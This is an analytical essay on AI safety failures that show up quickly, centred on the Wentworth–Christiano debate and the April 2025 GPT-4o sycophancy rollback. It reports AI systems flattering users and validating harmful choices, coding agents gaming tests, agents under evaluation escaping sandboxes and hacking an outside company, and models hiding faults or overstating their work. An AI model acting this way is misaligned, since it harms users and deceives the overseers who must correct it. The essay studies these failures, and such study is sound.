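# Fast-feedback AI safety failures with high real-world stakes

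## What is a fast-feedback failure, and when are its stakes high?

A fast-feedback failure is one whose signs an observer could see within minutes to days of running or releasing an AI system, whether or not anyone is looking. For example, a chatbot that starts to flatter its users shows the fault in its first replies. A slow-feedback problem shows its signs only after months or years, or only when it is too late to correct anything. If the only sign of a fault is the catastrophe itself, the fault counts as slow-feedback even if the catastrophe is sudden, because nobody had a usable warning.

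Some AI safety researchers think fast-feedback failures matter less because people can probably fix the problems they can see, as Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. How far that holds for failures with grave consequences depends on how soon people fix a problem after noticing it, and how much damage is done before then.

### How developers train, test and release a model

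A language model, the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, begins as a base model, which developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the training. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them to produce a reward signal, and an update to the model makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely.

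The reward signal is the score in this procedure, and it stands in for what the developer wants. It usually combines several measures. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these measures shape the resulting model.

Most such scores are proxies, as Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should) stands in for working code. A model can therefore raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Scoring well in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. In a mild case from 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and similar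 creatures. OpenAI had built a reward signal to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but the signal happened to favour answers that mentioned these creatures, and developers then trained new models on those answers.

Coding agents are language models that edit files, run commands and use tools to complete software tasks with little supervision. They go through the same kind of training, and their score often comes from passing tests.

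By its own account, OpenAI put candidate models through several checks before release in spring 2025. Staff ran standing sets of questions on mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and experienced testers talked to the model to judge how it felt to use. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The most capable models also went through red teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

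A model can act in the world well before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment among employees and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to restrict what the model can reach. After external deployment, a developer that hosts the model on its own machines can still edit the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), retrain the model, or roll users back to an earlier version. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, the developer can't do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded.

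### From first sign to removal

The life of a fast-feedback failure divides into four intervals:

- *First sign*: from the moment the system starts running to the moment an observable trace exists, in a reply, a log or a complaint.
- *Recognition*: from that trace to the moment someone with the power to act understands it as a failure.
- *Fix*: from recognition to a change that stops the failure where the developer applies it.
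- *Removal*: from the fix to the point at which no copy in use still has the failure.

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 went through all of them in under a week. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could move that quickly partly because it ran every copy of the model itself.

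Only the first interval is short by definition. A fast first sign doesn't imply that the other three will be short, because they depend on different things. Recognition depends on who reads the traces and how they interpret them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists automated monitoring, employee reports, user feedback, and notice from regulators or the press among the channels for detecting an incident. Someone must then judge whether the event qualifies as a safety incident, and that judgement can come long after the trace. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that an OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May 2026 that models under test had reached the open web. In July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

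The time to a fix depends on whether developers have found the cause of a failure or only the route it took. OpenAI's incident procedure separates immediate containment from longer-term solutions to root causes. Before the same break-in, OpenAI closed the holes its agents had been using to exploit an internal system, but by Rogero's account the agents found a new way to use that system days later. On a strict reading, the first patch was not a fix, because it ended one form of the behaviour but left the tendency in place.

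How quickly a model can be removed depends on who controls its copies. A company that serves a model from its own data centres can replace it overnight. Nobody can replace every copy of an open-weight model, so the fourth interval, removal, may never end even if the other three took an afternoon.

### Scale, severity and reversibility

The stakes of a failure are the harm it could do, so a high-stakes failure may, by luck, do none. Stakes have three parts: scale (how many people or systems the failure reaches), severity (how bad the harm is for each of them), and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the harm once the failure stops). In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) observes that writers on AI risk commonly use much the same criteria to separate existential risks from social ones.

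Developers have put numbers on the highest stakes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To qualify for the closest tracking, a risk must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or no feasible measure can remedy it. OpenAI has since been rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold, and includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

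The words "single incident" leave out harm spread thinly over millions of separate conversations. Such harm might never produce an incident of that size, but its total could be greater than the harm from one.

### A simple expression for harm

One common meaning of risk is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequence. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with medical advice: if a language model gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. To get from one consultation to a failure that many people meet over several days, multiply again by the number of exposures. As an illustration rather than a measuring instrument:

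*harm before removal = exposures per day × chance of harm per exposure × severity × days until removal*

We must also add to this whatever persists afterwards, such as a permanent injury or a dangerous file someone has already saved. For a failure present from the day of release, "days until removal" is the sum of all four intervals.

Suppose that a popular chatbot and a small specialist tool each develop a fault, that each instance of harm is equally bad, and that none of the harm persists. The numbers are invented.

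| | Popular chatbot | Specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per day | 500,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of harm per exposure | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Severity (units) | 1 | 1 |
| Days until removal | 4 | 365 |
| Harm before removal (units) | 20,000 | 3,650 |

The chatbot does more than five times as much damage as the tool, even though the tool is a thousand times more likely to do harm on any one use and its fault lasts about ninety times as long. If the chatbot's developer had removed the fault within a day, the chatbot would still have done 5,000 units of damage, more than the tool does in a year.

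Exposure on this scale is realistic. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) that OpenAI's head of consumer product put ChatGPT's weekly active users at 1.2 billion in November 2026. If each of them used it on only one day a week, about 170 million people would use it on an average day. Many would send more than one message, though not all to the same model.

A pre-release test can miss a fault that matters, and the first sign of it then comes from the public. With the chatbot's 1 in 100,000 chance of harm per conversation, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any harmful cases.

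Because the expression works with averages, it is poorly suited to cases like a jailbreak that helps one person build a weapon, where exposures are few, severity is enormous, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) uses a stricter measure based on the worst case. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one output can make to the value of the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions made before a model retrained on the latest data can take over. The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before retraining, and a situation is low-stakes when ρk is small relative to everything at stake.

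In that setting, Christiano aims to keep the system's total shortfall, relative to a well-aligned system, to order ρk√T over T decisions. The system keeps making mistakes, but its average shortfall per decision shrinks as retraining corrects them. Ignoring constant factors, the total is 100ρk after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01ρk per decision, and 1,000ρk after a million, or 0.001ρk per decision. Such bounds are provable for a simple class of learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers only a heuristic argument. The bound is not useful if ρk is large, so he has to assume that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, since either would prevent people from retraining them.

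Because k counts decisions rather than days, a response that is fast by human standards can still come after many decisions. At 500 million exposures a day, a four-day delay allows two billion decisions.

### Serious and decisive failures

A decisive failure either causes irreversible harm on the scale of a society or disables the means by which people would correct other serious failures. A failure can be serious without being decisive. An AI-assisted attack that killed sixty people would pass the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, and the harm to the victims and their families would be irreversible, but courts, engineers, regulators and the press would still be able to find the cause and act on it.

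"Decisive" usually has a narrower sense in this literature. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", and she applies the term to abrupt events that end humanity or permanently cripple its potential. The definition here includes disabling correction because a failure might kill nobody and still be decisive. For example, OpenAI says in the *Preparedness Framework* that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks" if it could get past sandboxing and monitoring. Whether losing that ability at one company would be decisive for everyone else depends on what others could still do to stop the model.

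Kasirzadeh argues that catastrophe could also arrive by accumulation, as smaller disruptions weaken institutions until an ordinary shock brings them down. Christiano allows for a similar world, in which no single decision matters much but things deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand. So a failure that is serious but not decisive on its own might contribute to a decisive outcome, though showing that it did would take evidence about the whole chain of events between them.

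### What would count as a counterexample

Three kinds of case challenge the claim about visible failures. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with, flattered or validated users even when this was untruthful or against their interests. Coding agents cheat on tasks, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing the code, and in 2026 agents being evaluated went as far as breaking into outside organisations. Jailbreaks are inputs or conversations that make a model give help its safeguards should refuse, which can include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

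A case counts against the claim only if it is quick to see, has high stakes, and is not reliably fixed by ordinary product work, meaning the testing, monitoring, patching and retraining that a company does anyway to keep its customers. The goblins were quick to see, but the stakes were low. An outage that takes down a hospital's software could be visible and grave, but the supplier has strong commercial reasons to repair it and will usually know when the repair has worked.

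The last condition is the hardest to judge, since companies announce fixes more readily than relapses. A fault would meet it by returning in the next model, surviving in copies beyond the developer's reach, or pleasing users enough that removing it would make the product less appealing, but not merely by being slow to repair once.

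## Why might problems that show up quickly matter less?

In most technical fields, people succeed by building something, seeing what goes wrong, changing it and trying again. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), discusses this iterative design loop in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He argues that if the loop is enough to align advanced AI, humanity will probably survive, since people can fix the problems they see or at least avoid making them worse. If AI does kill everyone, the loop most likely failed somewhere. He concludes that anyone who wants to reduce that risk should work mostly on futures where the loop fails.

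Problems that show up quickly can be severe, but extra work to prevent them may make less difference because they would be fixed soon anyway. Suppose a chatbot has a terrible fault, customers complain within a day, and the company repairs it within a week. If a safety researcher had spent the previous year preventing that fault, the work would have eliminated it only about a week sooner. That may well be worth doing, depending on how much harm the fault would have caused in that week.

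### How the loop breaks

AI safety researchers most often discuss two ways the feedback loop can fail. One is a sudden jump in capability, after which developers have to get the new system right on the first try. The other is deception, where a model behaves well to mislead its overseers, so they can't find the problem by running it and watching. Wentworth counts these among the most immediately dangerous failures, but he thinks some duller ones are more robust.

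The simplest reason is that training can hide a problem instead of fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also learn to make the program fail without reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, and the executive no longer hears about it. Wentworth sees the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that look good to human judges. This training fixes some faults, but even in a weak model it also favours faults that the judges tend to overlook. In one real case, a neural network controlling a robot hand learned to hold the hand in front of a ball, so that a human observer thought it had grasped the ball.

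One might object that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. Wentworth agrees that large organisations hide problems at every level, and that the public often learns of them only after a disaster, but argues that humanity survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone.

People can also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The design works, and the person publishes it without asking whether someone who builds it could easily turn it into a bomb. Nothing goes wrong when the generator is tested, so the tests give no reason to ask. Asking an AI which questions to ask helps only if the person can check the answer. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord with two advisers. One warns that the enemy's strange powder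 will explode, and the other says the ritual that produces it lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, and he can't easily find better advisers because non-experts are bad at telling good experts from bad ones. Sometimes the answer also takes too long to get. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a test would have had to run for decades, on a large scale, to reveal what the lead was doing to people.

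Wentworth gives the most weight to an argument he takes from Paul Christiano. Trial and error improves whatever people measure, and some goals are harder to measure than others. A campaigner can count which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but someone helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no comparable measure of success. Similarly, it is easy to measure how satisfied people say they are with their lives, but hard to measure whether they are living well. For a while, people can notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it, but Christiano describes a future in which this becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave the correction to trial and error too.

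Only some of these reasons involve slow feedback. The damage from leaded petrol took decades to appear, but the executive's silent failures reach customers the same day, and a chatbot that tells people what they like to hear does it from the first reply. Even when the evidence appears immediately, the feedback loop works only if someone looks for it, cares about what it shows, and changes the cause.

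### Repair without safety researchers

Wentworth explains in the comments under *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* why he expects such people to turn up. He writes that iterative design happens "automagically, for free" because it is part of ordinary business. Customers see problems in AI products, and companies have an incentive to fix them. Engineers notice faults, log them and eventually deal with them. Companies hire people to test products before release. Engineers will do much of the repair by collecting examples of the fault and training the model away from them, since this is one of the few easy tools they have in machine learning.

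All of this happens whether or not alignment researchers take part. Wentworth concludes that alignment research on RLHF has no counterfactual value in worlds where iteration works, because it doesn't change the chance of survival.

Commercial incentives give good reason to expect companies to fix faults that annoy paying customers, but less reason when those customers like the fault or when someone else bears the harm. A problem can also be obvious for a very long time without anyone solving it, as with epidemics, which people have seen for millennia and still haven't stopped.

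### The worlds in between

One commenter calls Wentworth's argument "structurally invalid" because it assumes that a loop either works or fails. Techniques like RLHF fix part of a problem and hide part of it. The commenter prefers a continuous scale of how well iteration works, with a threshold above which humanity survives. Research on RLHF moves the world up the scale, but may or may not move it past the threshold.

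Wentworth answers that the argument holds, because in worlds where iteration works, people survive without any deliberate research on RLHF. The commenter replies that iteration works in those worlds by producing particular techniques, and RLHF could be one of them. Wentworth agrees that it could, but argues that companies would develop it anyway.

The commenter then describes the worlds this leaves out. In some, RLHF works only because researchers studied it heavily in advance, for example by exploring debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In others, RLHF fails, but researchers found the failures early enough to develop something better. Wentworth concedes that he is making a substantive claim about probabilities. He thinks these middle worlds are rare enough to neglect, since it would take "a really weird accident" for ordinary business to fall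 just short and for a little extra research to make up the difference.

That sounds like a distribution with two peaks, one where alignment is easy and one where it is very hard. But Wentworth had also written that relying on iteration fails with probability close to 1, and the commenter points out that this leaves almost no probability for the easy peak. Wentworth then says that nearly all the probability lies on worlds where iteration fails to align AI. If he is wrong about that, he thinks nearly all of the rest lies on worlds where ordinary economic activity is enough. He summarizes this as "We are unlikely to hit/miss by a little bit".

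The commenter replies that even if this is right, it may not tell anyone what to do. If iteration can work, the most useful thing is probably still to prepare for the worlds that narrowly succeed or fail, because those are the worlds where preparation makes a difference. This might hold even if they make up 5% of the total rather than 50%. Wentworth ends by doubting that "do more of what everyone already does" is ever the best strategy. If iteration could align AI, he would expect the remaining danger to come from unlikely problems that iteration handles badly, since the default process would already have dealt with the rest.

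They agree that work is wasted on worlds that will be fine without it, but disagree about how likely the worlds between the easy and hard ones are. The answer also depends on whether anything other than iteration would help in the hard worlds. If nothing would, the middle worlds are the best target available, even if they are unlikely.

### A small model of the disagreement

A simple model makes the dispute precise, though it is an illustration and all its numbers are invented. Let *D* be the amount of iterative work that aligning AI requires, *E* the amount that companies will do by default, and *d* the extra amount that safety researchers could add. The extra work changes the outcome only if the default falls short and the total is enough:

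*chance that extra work decides the outcome = P(E < D ≤ E + d)*

In this example, difficulty runs from 0 to 100, with *E* = 50 and *d* = 6. A flat distribution makes every difficulty equally likely, while a two-peaked one puts most of the probability near the ends and spreads it evenly within each band.

| | Flat | Two-peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that *D* is between 0 and 20 | 20% | 49% |
| Chance that *D* is between 20 and 80 | 60% | 2% |
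| Chance that *D* is between 80 and 100 | 20% | 49% |
| Chance that default work is enough | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that extra work decides the outcome | 6% | 0.2% |

Default work is enough half the time in both columns, but the extra work is thirty times more likely to decide the outcome under the flat distribution. Wentworth's stated view is closer to a third distribution, with perhaps 2% in the easy band, 2% in the middle and 96% in the hard band. Under that distribution, the extra work has the same 0.2% chance of deciding the outcome, but the chance that default work is enough drops to 3%.

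Even with two peaks, Wentworth is right only if companies' default effort stops well short of the hard peak. If companies did 78 units of work by default, six more would reach into the hard band and would have about a 9.9% chance of deciding the outcome under the two-peaked distribution, compared with 6% under the flat one. So the value of extra iteration depends as much on how much work companies do by default as on the shape of the distribution.

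The commenter's rejoinder also fits in this model. Suppose researchers could put the same effort into an approach that helps only in the hard band. In the two-peaked case, the hard band has a 49% probability and extra iteration gains roughly 0.2%, so the other approach is better if it has more than about a 0.4% chance of working there. Someone who gives non-iterative research a one in fifty chance of success should therefore side with Wentworth, while someone who gives it one in a thousand should work on the thin middle.

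### A limit on the number of tries

Another commenter suggests that the first item on Wentworth's list should have been "irreversible catastrophe" rather than a sudden jump in capability. Iteration presumably finds a solution eventually, if there is one, but it may not do so within a fixed number of tries, *N*. With an extreme jump, *N* is zero. With slow progress and uncoordinated competition between developers, *N* is larger, but people can still miss the deadline. The problem may also change as systems become more capable, so later tries would address a somewhat different problem. Wentworth agrees, and explains that he had listed the most common framings rather than the best ones.

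In the model, a deadline makes *E* smaller. If each round of repair covers 10 units of difficulty, five rounds give the 50 units assumed above. If a catastrophe leaves time for only two rounds, the chance that default work is enough falls from 50% to 20% under the flat distribution, but only to 49% under the two-peaked one.

The clearest reason the speed of feedback matters is that faster feedback gives people more attempts at fixing a problem. Over five years, they can make at most two attempts to repair a fault that takes two years to appear. If a fault appears in a day and takes a month to repair, they can make nearly sixty. Other things being equal, they should have far more success with the fault that appears quickly.

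They have sixty tries only if each failure leaves them able to try again. If a fault can do irreparable damage the first time it appears, noticing it quickly doesn't help. Wentworth makes the same point about advice from an AI system that may be malicious, where acting on bad advice once could permanently break the loop. The reassuring version of the argument therefore holds only if feedback is quick and each failure does little harm. Christiano's low-stakes setting similarly requires that little damage occur before retraining.

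### Can people learn about the hidden problems from the visible ones?

Christiano disagrees with Wentworth about how much anyone can learn before the stakes become extreme. In the exchange about RLHF, a commenter says it is odd that Wentworth relies so heavily on Christiano's warning about measurement, since Christiano thinks the effect he warned about is much less important than Wentworth does.

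Christiano gives his own position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be fatal, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of a neural network. He thinks they can even study in advance whether a model will alter its behaviour to look better aligned than it is.

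He is most confident about reward hacking, which he argues researchers can almost certainly study in the laboratory beforehand, with clear measurements of whether a countermeasure works. He expects the results to carry over to systems that could seize power. For a reward-seeking system, altering a test and disabling the people who do the scoring are both ways to get a high score, though the second takes much more capability. He is less sure about deceptive alignment, and gives somewhat better than even odds that researchers could study it in the same way if it arises.

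If Christiano is right, a visible problem can be worth a safety researcher's time even though companies would have fixed it anyway. Companies want to stop the complaints, but customers don't ask them to find out which fixes will keep working as models improve. A researcher can use the same failure to study that.

A sceptic can reply that a model too weak to overpower its overseers provides limited evidence about one that could. Christiano partly agrees. He writes that it is not clear which laboratory failures resemble the dangerous ones, and that nobody is forced to solve alignment, because companies can probably build valuable products without doing so. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

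### Incentives in 2025 and 2026

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) argues for working on reward hacking partly with a point that reverses Wentworth's reasoning. It says that because real examples are so common in commercial models, feedback should be better than in many other areas of alignment, so researchers are more likely to make progress. The post also warns that less scrupulous researchers at AI companies may settle for quick fixes, such as training away the hacks they can see without checking for hacks they can't see.

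The same post gives reasons against working on reward hacking. Reward hacking makes models less usable and hinders further reinforcement learning, so companies have a strong incentive to fix it themselves. If they can't, outside researchers who succeed may speed up AI progress as well as improve safety. Some safety researchers also think most reward hacking has little to do with severe misalignment, and would rather study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

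A commenter on the post, whose view is close to Christiano's, considers current reward hacking highly analogous to the most frightening problems of this kind in future models. The commenter sees two main differences. People can still spot most of today's hacks with enough effort, and today's models will probably admit to them when questioned. These differences make current reward hacking easier to study, but both may disappear.

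In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimated how likely such problems were to improve by default. It described models that oversell their work, play down problems and sometimes cheat on hard tasks. It gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would greatly diminish within a year, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear.

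Those figures are for tasks about as hard to check as the ones in the post. Redwood Research thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can test the answer, and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. It is also somewhat sceptical that commercial incentives alone will solve the harder-to-measure versions. Much safety research is hard to check in these ways, so if developers fix only what commercial incentives push them to fix, AI systems could be dependable for most customers but not for safety researchers.

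Redwood partly agrees with Wentworth, since it also thinks ordinary business will probably deal with problems that are easy to notice. But problems don't divide neatly into visible and hidden ones, because the same tendency to overstate results can show up within minutes on a task with a clear test and go unnoticed for months on a task without one.

### Three premises that the cases can test

The claim that quickly visible problems matter less rests partly on premises about what companies do and what their fixes achieve, and there is evidence about both. It also depends on how difficult alignment is and whether laboratory results on reward hacking will hold for far more capable systems, which no case from 2025 or 2026 can settle.

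Testing the premise that companies fix visible problems by default requires knowing who noticed a failure and why they acted. Wentworth counts the work of a company's own testers and engineers as part of this default, so a repair by its staff supports the premise. Evidence against it would be a company that knew of a fault but kept it because users liked the result or because removing it would have made the product less capable. Lawsuits are harder to classify because they are an ordinary cost of business but usually come after the harm.

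Wentworth hardly needs the premise that fixes arrive before serious harm, because he is concerned with extinction, and survivors of a lesser harm can try again. The premise matters to anyone who also cares about lesser harms, or who thinks a quick failure could use up the remaining tries.

Wentworth's argument assumes that a fix removes the problem, but he also gives a reason to doubt this. He expects ordinary business to repair the problems people can see, yet one of the failures he considers most likely is that an organisation sees a problem in advance, trains against it without addressing the cause, and ends up with a problem that is harder to notice. If ordinary repairs usually go this way, the best time to work on a failure may be while it is still visible.

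*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposes an experiment that would test this premise. Researchers would train a model on tasks that allow many different hacks, and use a weaker and a stronger model as inspectors. Both inspectors can detect easy hacks, but only the stronger one can detect hard hacks, unless the model being trained describes what it is doing. The researchers would then train against only the easy hacks and count the hard ones. If the hard hacks also decline, the training has reduced the model's underlying tendency to hack. If they continue or become subtler, a developer with only the weaker inspector would detect no hacks and believe the problem was solved.

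## How did the April 2025 ChatGPT update pass its tests and come to be withdrawn?

The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mention better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Neowin (2025) noted that the company published no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify.

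Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT's extravagant praise. CNN (2025) described one user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment". Another user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." A third pitched a joke business selling excrement on a stick. According to VentureBeat, the model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

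These screenshots show what the model could produce, but they are poor evidence of how often it did so. Some of the people who posted them were deliberately provoking the model. In one test, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger. The same text could also get different replies. The Verge reported that GPT-4o had praised a user who claimed to have stopped their medication and to be hearing radio signals, but it gave a more measured answer when a Verge editor entered the same text. OpenAI didn't dispute the general pattern, and said in its post of 2 May that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

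### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI explained the fault in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published three days later, gave a more detailed explanation, which OpenAI called an early assessment.

According to that assessment, the update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its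 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. OpenAI did not give its reward weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer higher than a flattering one, user ratings do the reverse, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
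|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from user ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings have 10% of the weight | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if ratings have 20% of the weight | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if ratings have 40% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If ratings start with 10% of the weight and each of three changes adds ten percentage points, the candid answer still scores higher after any one change. With all three changes, the flattering answer scores higher, so training favours it. A developer who tests each change separately would not see this reversal.

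ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into another, may have added to the problem. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Other accounts partly support this explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company's teams examined what went into the update and decided they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But on the Monday after the release, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025) that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and had since found an antidote. Both the weighting and the system message could have contributed,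 but neither of OpenAI's posts reports an experiment that removes the changes one by one, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

The general danger was well known. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a 2022 study in which Anthropic, a rival developer, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't remove sycophancy and may help preserve it.

### Why the checks let it through

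The update generally did well on OpenAI's standing sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically measured it. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. A way to test for sycophancy was already known, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

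The trial with a small number of users favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it compared several versions. Engineers had made many candidates and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

User approval served as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose one version over the others. The trial couldn't expose the model's flattery because everything it measured would tend to improve as the flattery got worse. People who enjoy flattery give more thumbs-up ratings, prefer the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison, and come back more often. Real improvements have the same effects, so the totals can't be used to tell a more useful model from a more flattering one.

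A bigger trial would only have made the company more confident that people preferred the worse model. If 55% of people prefer the flattering version, a trial with 1,000 comparisons estimates that share to within about three percentage points, and one with 100,000 to within about 0.3. To find the fault, the company would have had to measure something besides approval, for example by having someone score a sample of the replies for sycophancy.

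Before the launch, some of the expert testers who read the model's replies told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a stronger warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had said HH felt off. The team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never became a formal finding.

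The company then chose to launch the update, which had good test results and happy trial users, even though some testers had a bad feeling about it. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision had some justification, since testers' impressions can be wrong and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But the good results came from tests that either didn't measure sycophancy or rewarded it, so they were no reason to dismiss this doubt.

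Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, thought the problem went beyond one bad decision. In posts quoted by VentureBeat, he called sycophancy "the inevitable result" of using such trials to shape a model's personality, and said the same was happening with Microsoft's Copilot. The mechanism supports his claim for trials that measure only approval. If the developer also measures other things, the result depends on what they are and how much weight they get.

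### Five days in April

OpenAI's two posts and the press reports give this sequence:

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout. Chief executive Sam Altman announces the update, and within ten minutes a user complains that the model has been acting like a yes-man. |
| Saturday 26 April | Staff monitor early use, internal signals and user feedback. |
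| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving. Altman says publicly that fixes are coming. Late that night, OpenAI changes the system prompt. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says the rollback is complete for free users, with paying users to follow. OpenAI publishes its first explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second explanation. |

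The first sign was the testers' unease before the release, though OpenAI doesn't say how long before. Peters records the public complaint on Friday in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*. The user wrote that the model had been like this "lately", so the complaint may have been partly about the previous version.

It is less clear when OpenAI recognized the problem. Altman responded to the complaint by saying that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters, and that OpenAI would fix it. PC Gamer (2025) reproduces that reply with Friday's date, but OpenAI says the problem became clear only by Sunday. On Friday, Altman may have considered the flattery a matter of style rather than a reason to withdraw the update. Even on Sunday, he called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" while saying that parts of it were very good. OpenAI therefore took between one and three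 days from the start of the rollout to recognize the problem, or longer if counted from the testers' first doubts.

The first fix, a change to the system prompt, followed within hours because it needed no retraining. OpenAI says it made the change to reduce much of the harm before the rollback. The fix was only partial. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than changes in training do.

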